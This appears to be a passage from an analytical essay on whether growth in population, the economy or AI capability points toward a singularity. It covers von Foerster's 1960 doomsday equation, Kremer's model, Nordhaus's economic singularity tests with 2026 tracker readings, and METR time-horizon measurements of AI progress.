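The table compares the equation with the UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN figure (billions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 14% too high |
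| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 60% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.30 | 58 times too high |

For 33 years the real population was larger than the equation predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The equation's prediction overtook the real population in December 1993, according to current UN figures. MacEachern gives about the same date in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026).

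The equation's prediction that growth would keep accelerating failed long before the population fell below the curve in 1993. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026, so it was about 1.5% in 1960 and should have risen every year. The real rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The real rate fell below the curve's rate in 1974, but the population was then 12% above the curve, which took almost twenty years to catch up.

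Doubling times support the same conclusion. World population took 47 years to grow from two billion to four, between 1927 and 1974, and about 48 years to grow from four billion to eight. On the curve, the second doubling takes only 23 years.

Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) cites the demographer Dean Spears's explanation that the population boom came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children, and that mortality could not keep falling at the same pace forever. This is only part of the answer, because people kept living longer after growth slowed. According to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, life expectancy rose from 48 years in 1960 to 66 in 2000. Births per woman fell from 5.07 in 1965 to 2.75 in 2000 and are now 2.23. The equation failed mainly because people chose to have smaller families, which it did not allow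 for.

Demographers attacked the paper from the start, sometimes with weak arguments. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) mentions one objection, that the population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. That is true, but on the paper's curve the doubling time stays above nine months until the spring of 2025, when there would already have been about 120 billion people. Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Instead, as MacEachern observes, it did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that did not make its account of the future right.

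Von Foerster's subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the past. He and his students also wanted people to prevent this by cutting the birth rate to about half, and the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. These points are a fair defense of them as advocates, but the condition reduces the prediction to a calculation of what would happen if past growth continued. They had also claimed more than that, writing that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

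### More people, more ideas

The failure refutes the extrapolation. It does not refute the idea that, for most of history, a larger population grew faster because it was larger. The economist Michael Kremer argued for this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which goes back to one million BC. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, summarize his model in three equations:

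Y/L = ȳ

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = BLA

L is the population, A is technology, Y is total output and B is a constant. The first equation keeps output per person at a fixed subsistence level, ȳ, because any surplus feeds more children. The second makes output rise with technology and labor, but less than proportionally (α is between 0 and 1), because more people have to share the same land. In the third, technology grows in proportion to both the population and existing technology, because twice as many people have twice as many chances of a good idea, and everyone can use it.

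The first two equations together determine how many people a given technology can support. If α is a half, that number is simply proportional to A. The third equation says that the growth rate of technology is BL, so the population also grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dL/dt = ((1 − α)/α)BL²

This is von Foerster's hyperbola with r equal to 2, but Kremer derives the exponent from assumptions about food and ideas. People can check these assumptions separately.

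Bellina and colleagues, whose model of milestones relied on combinations, get the same exponent for population in a less convincing way. They reason that reproduction takes two people and that the number of possible pairs is proportional to the square of the population. But a town that doubles in size has about twice as many couples, not four times as many, because people do not have children with everyone they could have met. The extra growth has to come from something one person can share with everybody, such as ideas.

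Kremer found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The next table provides a rough check, using the dates that Johansen and Sornette give for each population level and Statistics Times figures for 2026. If the growth rate were exactly proportional to population, every number in the last column would be the same.

| Population | Time taken | Average growth per year | Growth per billion people |
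|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 600 million | about 1,600 years | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 600 million to 1 billion | 204 years | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 123 years | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| 2 to 3 billion | 33 years | 1.2% | 0.49% |
| 3 to 4 billion | 14 years | 2.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 to 5 billion | 13 years | 1.7% | 0.38% |
| 5 to 6 billion | 12 years | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 8.3 billion (2026) | – | 0.83% | 0.10% |

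Until the 1970s, population growth sped up as the population rose, as Kremer's model requires. The model also requires the ratio of the growth rate to population to stay constant, but this ratio increased almost sixfold and then fell all the way back. The model therefore matches the direction of change for most of history, but it doesn't account for the extra speed of the industrial period or the slowdown after it.

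Kremer's other evidence compares regions instead of tracing growth over time. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and for thousands of years ideas could not easily travel between them. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest where the most people lived, and it did. When Europeans crossed the oceans, Eurasia and Africa together were well ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Tasmania, the smallest of the four, came last.

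This comparison is better evidence for the feedback than any fitted hyperbola, because it tests the theory against four separate histories instead of one world total. But four cases are few, and large regions have other advantages. Eurasia, for example, had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have helped both its population and its technology. The comparison makes Kremer's mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it was.

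The model also helps show which part of the feedback between population and ideas failed in the twentieth century. In the model, people produce ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow. The second step depends on output per person staying at subsistence. Once output grew faster than the population, people became richer, and richer people had fewer children. Larger populations may still produce more ideas, but population figures can no longer test this, because new ideas now mostly make people better off instead of more numerous.

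### Guesses about the distant past

All of these comparisons use figures for periods when nobody counted the world's population. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, centered his critique on this problem in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that estimates of ancient population and output are too unreliable, and often too close to guesswork, to show whether growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years or mainly jumped at the industrial revolution.

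The 1960 equation matched its 24 population estimates to within about 7%, and it gives about 95 million people for the beginning of the Christian era. Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette used UN figures to put the population at that time at about 300 million. The 7% therefore measures how well the curve fitted the estimates available in 1960, and is little evidence that it fitted the actual population.

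The early figures matter because they can help distinguish a hyperbola from a serious alternative, a series of exponentials. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described the history of world output as three exponential phases: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. The growth rate stays constant within each phase and changes quickly between phases, whereas a hyperbola requires it to rise continuously, including during the thousands of years of farming.

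Sparse data hide this difference. Suppose an economy grew at 0.07% a year until 1800 and at 3.5% a year afterwards, but historians have figures only for 1500 and 1900. They will calculate average growth of about 0.9% a year, which looks on a chart like an intermediate stage in a gradual acceleration, although the economy never grew at that rate. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson also plotted world output on a log-log chart, with time counted back from 2050. He got a reasonably straight line with wiggles at the transitions, so the same numbers can look like a hyperbola or like three exponentials.

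Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the case for a hyperbola more than it weakens the broad claim that growth has accelerated. Even with imprecise ancient statistics, the world economy clearly grows faster now than it did in Roman times. But choosing between a hyperbola and a series of phases requires knowing whether growth sped up *during* the farming era, for which the data are worst.

Hanson's sum of exponentials never reaches infinity, but another jump in the growth rate as large as the earlier ones would still be enormous. If an economy that doubles every 20 years grew a hundred times as fast, it would double in about ten weeks, and it is hard to imagine human affairs continuing as before. However, the three phases contain only two transitions, which is very little to base a forecast on. The model can describe a new phase after it starts, but it does not explain why one would start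 or predict when.

### Dates that move

Later researchers also used hyperbolic or similar curves, but got later dates. The physicists Johansen and Sornette estimated that the singularity would occur in 2052, plus or minus ten years. They fitted several equations to UN population figures up to 1998. A simple power of the time remaining became infinite in 2078. When they added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, the best fit gave 2056 and the second best 2079.

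The ten-year margin comes from refitting the oscillating curve after adding or removing a few data points. It leaves out the version that stopped in 1970, which gave a clearly different answer. It also omits uncertainty about which equation is right, even though changing the equation moved the date by more than twenty years. With their published constants, the simple curve gives roughly 12 billion people for 2026 and the best oscillating curve roughly 14 billion, both already far too high.

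Johansen and Sornette say that world output and population reach their singularities at the same time. But for output they set the date by hand, trying 2040, 2050 and 2060, instead of estimating it from the data. They reported that the curve described the data quite satisfactorily with these dates, which is compatible with a common date around 2052 but provides little evidence for one.

They knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970, and explained this as the "rounding-off" of a singularity. A spinning coin turns faster and faster as it settles on a table. In an idealized model its speed becomes infinite, but friction stops a real coin first. They expected real populations to leave the curve before the critical date in a similar way. The slowdown began about 80 years before that date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

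The general point is sound, but a physicist can measure the friction on a coin and calculate when it will take over. Johansen and Sornette had no such measurement, and inferred the rounding-off from the slowdown it was supposed to explain. They also allowed for very different futures around 2052, including a severe recession, a balance with nature and the colonization of other planets. If growth can stop accelerating eighty years early and almost anything can follow, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the date was wrong.

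In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the growth equation and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Each shock changes the level from which later growth proceeds, so the same data give a range of dates at which output could become infinite. The median date was 2047, though Roodman did not take the infinity literally. His range accounts for chance, which a single fitted curve ignores, but it still depends on the assumption that growth follows a power law and on the ancient figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

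Von Foerster and colleagues had noticed that the predicted doomsday date depends on when someone does the calculation, and they presented the change over time as growing accuracy. They claimed that Charlemagne, with the population data he could have had around 800, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, they said, the uncertainty was down to about ten years.

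This improvement in precision looks less impressive when compared with the time remaining until the forecast date. Charlemagne's margin of 300 years was about a quarter of the 1,227 years remaining until 2027, and Elizabeth's margin of 110 years was also about a quarter of the time remaining. For Napoleon and the scientists of 1960, the fraction was about a seventh. The forecast therefore became more precise mostly because the date was closer. "Accurate" meant only that the earlier calculations would have agreed with the one from 1960, which turned out to be wrong.

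On a hyperbola, the time left before population reaches infinity is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Each year's growth rate therefore implies a date for infinity, and anyone can use the UN figures to see how that date changes from year to year.

| Year of the calculation | Growth rate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.58% | 2024 |
| 1963 | 2.28% | 2007 |
| 1970 | 2.06% | 2019 |
| 1990 | 1.76% | 2047 |
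| 2000 | 1.35% | 2074 |
| 2026 | 0.83% | 2147 |

Between 1963 and 2026, a period of 63 years, the implied date of the singularity moved 140 years later. The date from a fit to two thousand years of data also moves later, but more slowly, because the older points limit how much new data can change the fit. If a quantity follows a hyperbola, the date should stay the same as new data come in, so a date that keeps moving later suggests that the curve no longer applies.

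The same historical data are compatible with dates more than seventy years apart for when the 1960 model's population becomes infinite. *End of the world in 2026*, an interactive demonstration of the model, lets readers choose the constants and suggests 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 as another reasonably good fit. The somewhat higher exponent compensates for the later date.

### From population to technology

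In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cybernetics researcher Heylighen argues that hyperbolic growth "has simply shifted" from the number of people to "human potential", which includes their health, education and wealth. He reasons that as the world becomes safer, evolution favors investing more in each child over having many children. Healthier and better-educated people invent more, and their inventions improve the next generation's health and education. He estimates from this process that a singularity will occur around 2040, which he interprets as the moment when people and the internet form a kind of global brain.

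Heylighen's proposal offers a reason for the fall in family size and predicts where the effort should go instead. He admits that human potential may be hard to quantify, but adds that technology should then grow hyperbolically too, and that productivity indices could show this.

The model he borrows does not support this prediction, however. It comes from Korotayev and his coworkers, who describe population (N) and technology (T) with two equations:

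dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here a, b and c are constants, and bT is the number of people that technology can support. The equations account for more than 99% of the variation in population estimates between 500 BC and 1962. But if N stops growing, technology grows exponentially at the constant rate cN under the second equation. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, and in this model technological growth would slow as the population fell.

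To recover hyperbolic growth, Heylighen has to multiply N by the potential of each person and assume that this potential keeps rising as technology improves. It could rise as any fixed positive power of T, however small. The entire forecast depends on this assumption, and he offers no measurements to support it.

He does offer one measured trend, the speed of sending information. A letter on horseback carried about 0.03 bits per second over a month's journey, a telegraph 3, a 1960s computer connection 300, and a basic modem around 2007 about 60,000. The best optical fibers carried billions. He concludes that the speed rose a hundred billion times in 200 years, much faster than exponentially. That figure compares an average letter with the best fiber. Comparing the letter with the basic modem instead gives an increase of about two million times.

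The main weakness of rescuing the claim this way is that people can choose the quantity after seeing the data. Thousands of technologies improve at different and changing rates, so some will be accelerating at any moment. People can therefore always find a quantity that fits and switch to another when it slows down, which makes the claim unfalsifiable.

Heylighen would have to name one index of productivity, state how quickly its growth rate should rise, and accept the result for his change of quantity to be as legitimate as the astronomers' appeal to an unseen planet. His suggestion about productivity partly does this, and the economist William Nordhaus has since looked for that kind of acceleration in economic data.

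A shift from human to AI researchers could meet this standard more easily. In Kremer's third equation, L is the number of people who might have an idea. AI systems that do research would also count toward L, as they do in economists' models of an intelligence explosion. The end of the population explosion is not evidence against this possibility, because chip factories do not become less productive when their owners get richer. The population record does not show that it will happen either, since only people did research throughout that period. The record does suggest measuring how much research AI systems do and whether progress speeds up as that amount increases.

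## Economic tests of an approaching singularity

Faster computers do not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster, because people also need food, houses and medical care, which take labor, energy and materials to produce. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model around this point and used it to work out what government statistics would show if computers were about to transform the economy. A revision, Nordhaus (2017), and the journal article, Nordhaus (2021), have the same title. He counts economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years.

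### Why substitution matters

The model's outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much businesses switch to an input when it gets cheaper. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and businesses use 1.25% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and spending on computing rises by about 0.25% relative to spending on labor. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 0.8% more, so spending on computing falls relative to spending on labor.

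In the model, businesses make a single product from information capital (computers, software and similar assets) and labor, which stands for all the conventional inputs:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Y is output, K is information capital, A is the productivity of that capital and L is labor. Businesses invest a fixed share, s, of output in new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. All technological progress takes the form of growth in A. If g stands for a growth rate, output grows at

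g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks toward zero as computing improves, labor becomes the bottleneck, and output per worker eventually stops growing. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate. For example, with α at one-third, a constant labor force and technological progress of 10% a year, output grows by 5% a year.

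If the elasticity stays above 1, α rises toward 1. Almost all output then comes from capital, and businesses turn part of that output into more capital. In the limit, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Capital then grows at the rate scA − δ, which keeps rising because A does. If A grows 10% a year, this growth rate eventually doubles about every seven years.

Nordhaus calls this unbounded growth, but output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's formula for computing, so the model has no mathematical singularity.

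To check that the acceleration would not take millennia, Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labor, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital-augmenting progress (growth in A) of 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%.

Wage growth also sped up, reaching 200% a year in year 80. Workers' share of output shrank toward zero, but output grew so fast that they still became much richer. Falling wages would therefore not be a sign of this kind of singularity unless some workers were easier to replace than others. In a variant where machines can perfectly replace unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall along with the price of capital.

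### Six tests on American data

The table lists the six tests in the published article, with the data and results from the 2017 revision. The second test uses total factor productivity, which is the part of output that more labor and capital cannot explain.

| Test | What the model predicts | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Above 1 | Earlier studies, and non-farm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method |
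| Productivity growth | Rising | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising toward 100% | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Private capital, adjusted for quality, 1960–2012 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
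| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Positive: information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% to 10.1% |
| Productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | Faster growth in industries that use information technology | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative: no general acceleration |

The 2015 version has seven tests, five of which were negative. It tests whether the price of capital goods fell ever faster and wages rose ever faster, as they should if a singularity is approaching, and finds that neither did. The later versions replace these tests with the elasticity and measurement tests.

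Nordhaus's seventh test in 2015 was whether consumers spend a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they do, those goods increasingly determine the growth of the economy. Using up to 90 categories of American spending since 1929, he found a slight tendency for spending to shift away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. By 2017 he had concluded that consumer demand could not cause a singularity anyway, since it could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

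The elasticity test looks somewhat worse for the model than "ambiguous" suggests. Capital's share can rise because businesses easily substitute capital for labor or because new technology favors capital, and the estimate depends on which explanation a researcher allows. The estimated elasticity for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology favors neither input and 0.66 if it can steadily favor one. The model assumes that all progress goes into capital, so the lower estimate is more consistent with it. All of Nordhaus's estimates that allow technology to steadily favor one input are below 1, although some are too imprecise to rule out 1.

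Information capital did better when he examined it separately. Its elasticity was above 1 over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but between 2000 and 2015 it was 1.25 for software and only 0.60 for computers. Businesses were buying more computing power, but not enough to make up for the falling price.

The test of capital relative to output is the hardest to interpret. In the simulation, the ratio of effective capital to output grows 32-fold while capital's share of income doubles from 40% to 80%, but after that the ratio can grow only about threefold more. If statisticians count machines without adjusting for their quality, the ratio eventually falls, because each machine produces more. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab website that updates the tests every month, drops this one because its direction is unclear.

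The measurement test addresses a common complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the benefits of new technology. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that buy them, such as airlines, would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs, but they did not. Productivity grew by far the fastest in the computer and electronics industry, at 7.6% a year, and even there growth slowed after 2000.

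Nordhaus separately checks consumers' own purchases of information technology, which he puts at about 2.5% of output. He supposes that the statistics understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year and calculates that this would hide only 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), which is large compared with productivity growth of 1.0% but far below the 20% that would count as a singularity.

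### What "not near" depends on

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. Even the two positive tests imply that it is about a century away. At the rate of increase since 2000, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. In the 2015 version, he called the conclusion tentative and invited people who worry about a singularity to keep repeating the tests.

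The dates are less certain than the signs because they come from extending trends in a straight line, and he admits that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen. His measure includes all income other than pay, so part of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors.

More importantly, the dates depend on the assumption that machines will replace labor no more easily in the future than in the past. The table shows how much this assumption matters. It applies the model's formula to a rise in capital's share from 40%, roughly its 2015 level, to 80%, with effective capital per worker growing by 20% a year.

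| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effective capital per worker needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 49 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 20 |
| 5 | 9-fold | 12 |

A better kind of AI could raise the elasticity itself. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft crew, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. Estimates from a period when almost every machine needed a human operator are therefore weak evidence about machines that need none.

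Bottlenecks, which Thorstad expects to slow AI development, may also explain why past automation has not sped up growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives the example of agriculture. Machines made farming vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming became a small part of the economy and further progress in it added little to total growth. Once machines can do every task, no human bottleneck remains. Automation could therefore have little effect on growth for decades, then a large effect as it reaches the last few tasks.

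This is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 2100, but it does not show that the last tasks will soon be automated. A few may never be, for example because people want a human carer.

### A failed model

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson took the 2015 results as evidence against the model. He noted that the data contradicted four of its six predictions about production, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were also below 1. He added that many other economic models of a singularity were possible, and challenged readers to find a simple one that fits the data better.

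Hanson's reading of the tests is fairer than calling them a refutation of the singularity claim. The tests show that the American economy was not following the model's path up to about 2014. They do not contradict the model's claim that growth would accelerate if information capital could easily replace everything else, because that condition had apparently not been met.

His challenge also applies to people who expect a singularity. If they reject this model, they should say which statistics their model predicts will change, and when. Hanson's own account of history has three exponential phases with quick transitions between them, so it predicts a constant growth rate until the next transition begins. On that view, growth in 2014 should have been ordinary whether or not a transition was coming.

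### A sudden change driven by research

In a LessWrong forum discussion also titled *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, one commenter raises a more basic objection, arguing that Nordhaus missed the point by looking only at past economic data. The commenter argues that if AI systems start to improve themselves once they cross some threshold, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data" until then.

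The objection is right about an intelligence explosion that takes place mostly inside AI companies. If AI systems took over AI research and made ten years of progress in one, their new abilities would affect productivity statistics only after other businesses had bought the systems and reorganized their work around them. Information capital could also remain a small share of all capital throughout, because better software can run on the same computers.

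Researchers can measure AI systems' share of research before the threshold is crossed, so "by definition" is too strong. Davidson expects statistics such as capital's share to give more warning than total output, and figures on machine learning itself to give more still. He thinks the test results lower the probability of growth above 30% a year before 2040, but hardly change it for the period between 2050 and 2100. This is reasonable, because the economy can change a great deal in thirty years. However, he says he does not know how much warning the tests would give.

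The tests are therefore most relevant to a gradual economic takeoff, in which information capital spreads through the economy, takes a growing share of income and speeds up growth over decades. They also apply to less extreme forecasts. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* distinguishes a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution, from growth that keeps accelerating. The productivity test would eventually detect either, but it could not distinguish them at first because a single rise in growth looks the same in both cases.

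Economic tests can only partly assess the broader singularity claim. Human affairs as we know them could end without a period of 20% growth, for example if a superintelligent system took control before businesses had made much use of it. American data also cannot rule out a takeoff that begins in another country.

### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab applies three of the six tests to current statistics and also uses other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It leaves out the elasticity and hidden productivity because both are hard to measure regularly. As of July 2026, it saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. The table compares its ratings with the earlier results.

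| Indicator | Nordhaus's result | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Slower than in the 1950s | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Rising slowly | Strong evidence: still rising |
| Information equipment | Share of all capital fell between 1990 and 2012 | Mild evidence: share of business equipment back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software and research | Share of all capital rose slowly | Strong evidence: share of business capital still rising |

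None of the test results has changed. Productivity growth still does not support the model, but the shares of capital and information capital still do. Labor receives the income that capital does not, so its share has continued to fall. The only trend that has reversed is in information equipment, which was declining when Nordhaus did his tests and has since recovered.

For each indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019, takes the trend's level in 2010, and simulates how far the indicator would normally stray from that level. An indicator in the top 5% of the simulated values counts as "strong evidence", and one in the next 15% as "mild evidence". An indicator that has kept rising since 2010 can therefore earn a high rating even if its trend has not accelerated. This choice is defensible because the model predicts rising shares, but slow growth in capital's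 share began long before modern AI and may have other causes.

Six of the twelve indicators show mild or strong evidence. If there had been only random variation since 2010, about 20% of them, or two or three, would be expected to do so. The higher count also calls for caution, because three of the six measure the share of some kind of information capital, so the six are not independent.

The other indicators are also mixed. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, while total output and energy consumption are growing at about their normal rates. Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, are somewhat high. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of them from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker to mild evidence in July 2026, although its description of them did not change.

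Economists disagree on which way interest rates should move as a singularity approaches. The tracker treats high rates as a sign of takeoff, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and because capital should become more productive. Nordhaus wrote that rates would fall to zero, but his equation, Y = cAK, supports the tracker, because output per unit of capital and the return on investing in capital both keep growing.

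### A boom or a takeoff

A boom in spending on computers can produce some of the same figures as the early part of a takeoff. Buying more computers raises information capital's share of all capital, even if the computers turn out to be a bad investment, and running them increases electricity use. The share can also rise without any increase in computing power if chips become scarce and expensive, because statisticians value the capital stock at current prices.

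In the model, by contrast, information capital's share grows while its price falls, because businesses keep finding new ways to use it in place of labor. The share should also keep growing after an unusual burst of spending ends, and output should accelerate as it does. The present figures show a growing share but no acceleration. This could be a boom, or a takeoff too recent to have affected output.

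Early signs can be misleading, as they were in the last computer boom. Real wages in the United States grew by 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990 and 2.0% a year in the 1990s. Productivity growth also picked up until the mid-2000s. Tests applied around 2000 would have found wages, productivity and information capital all moving in the predicted direction. Wage growth then fell to 1.1% a year, productivity growth slowed and computers' share of capital declined.

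A newer indicator separates the two explanations better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If a computer costs $1,000 and its maker pays $600 for parts, the calculation also divides that $600 between the suppliers' workers and owners, and so on down to the raw materials. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid human labor at any stage.

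A boom that depends on engineers and factory workers would leave this figure well below 100%, however much companies spent. A takeoff like the one in the model would raise it in the industries that make information capital, but in electronics it is flat or falling slightly.

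## Evidence from measurements of AI progress

An intelligence explosion would probably show up in tests of AI systems long before it showed up in national economic statistics. But AI ability has no natural unit, so the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chalmers could avoid measuring general intelligence by choosing a narrower ability, such as programming, but charting that ability still requires choosing a scale.

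### What survives a change of scale

Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies those odds by about 1.8 every year. In the growth equation dA/dt = kAʳ, r is 0 if A is the rating and 1 if A is the odds, although both measure the same program.

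Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. If A grows double-exponentially, log A grows exponentially and log log A grows linearly. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether its progress is accelerating, because they measure it on different scales.

Growth to infinity at a finite date is harder to remove by changing the measure. If A becomes infinite on a certain day, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of A grows without limit as A does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a mathematical singularity, the other has one at the same time.

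A sudden change of pace also appears on every smooth scale. If progress doubles in speed overnight, its speed doubles on all of them, because the conversion rate between two scales is the same just before and just after the change. A gradual acceleration over several years may disappear on another scale, because the conversion rate can change as ability rises.

The same progress can become infinite on a measure that has no ceiling while staying finite on one that does. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in every 100 hours of work, and its developers remove one of the ten each month. After t months, the average time between errors is 100/(10 − t) hours, which is 10 hours at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This average follows an exact hyperbola even though the developers removed errors at a steady rate. Ord compares such cases to the infinity that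 physicists once found at the event horizon of a black hole, which turned out to come from their choice of coordinates.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress uses a measure of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long human programmers take to complete a set of software tasks, then fits a curve relating each AI model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. The table uses the horizons that Lee (2026) gives in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

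| Model | Released | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling times shrink, as they would if AI were speeding up its own development. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time would be eight months if the horizon were 5 hours and six weeks if it were 66. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. By May 2026 the best horizon had reached 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the set. As Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the horizon would be much shorter if METR required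 80% success instead of 50%.

The longer record shows a single speed-up more clearly than a continuing acceleration. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that it has doubled about every three and a half months for recent models. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the horizon's growth to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in its own index of AI capabilities to April 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering.

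AI progress almost doubled in speed in 2024, when AI systems did little AI research, so such an acceleration can happen without a feedback loop. Later accelerations are therefore weaker evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which is based on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like that.

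Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR's own *Notes* support part of this criticism, reporting that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

AI agents are less capable at real AI research than at METR's tasks, but their ability is not necessarily growing more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The horizon for real research at OpenAI was therefore only a few hours, months after METR's had reached 16 hours. In October, the success rate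 was 11 points lower on the tasks that were twice as long. If it kept falling by 11 points with each doubling of task length, the agents would match their March score of 23% on tasks about four times as long as before. That would mean the task length had doubled every three and a half months, the same as METR's recent figure.

Naam reaches a different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by requiring 80% success. By that standard, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both calculations can be right, because an agent can quickly get better at occasionally finishing long tasks while its reliability on short ones improves slowly.

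Ord's objection would apply even if METR had an endless supply of longer tasks. A system with an infinite time horizon could do one kind of computer work with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Time horizons could therefore become infinite on the date predicted by a fitted hyperbola without any intelligence explosion.

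### Estimating the research returns ratio

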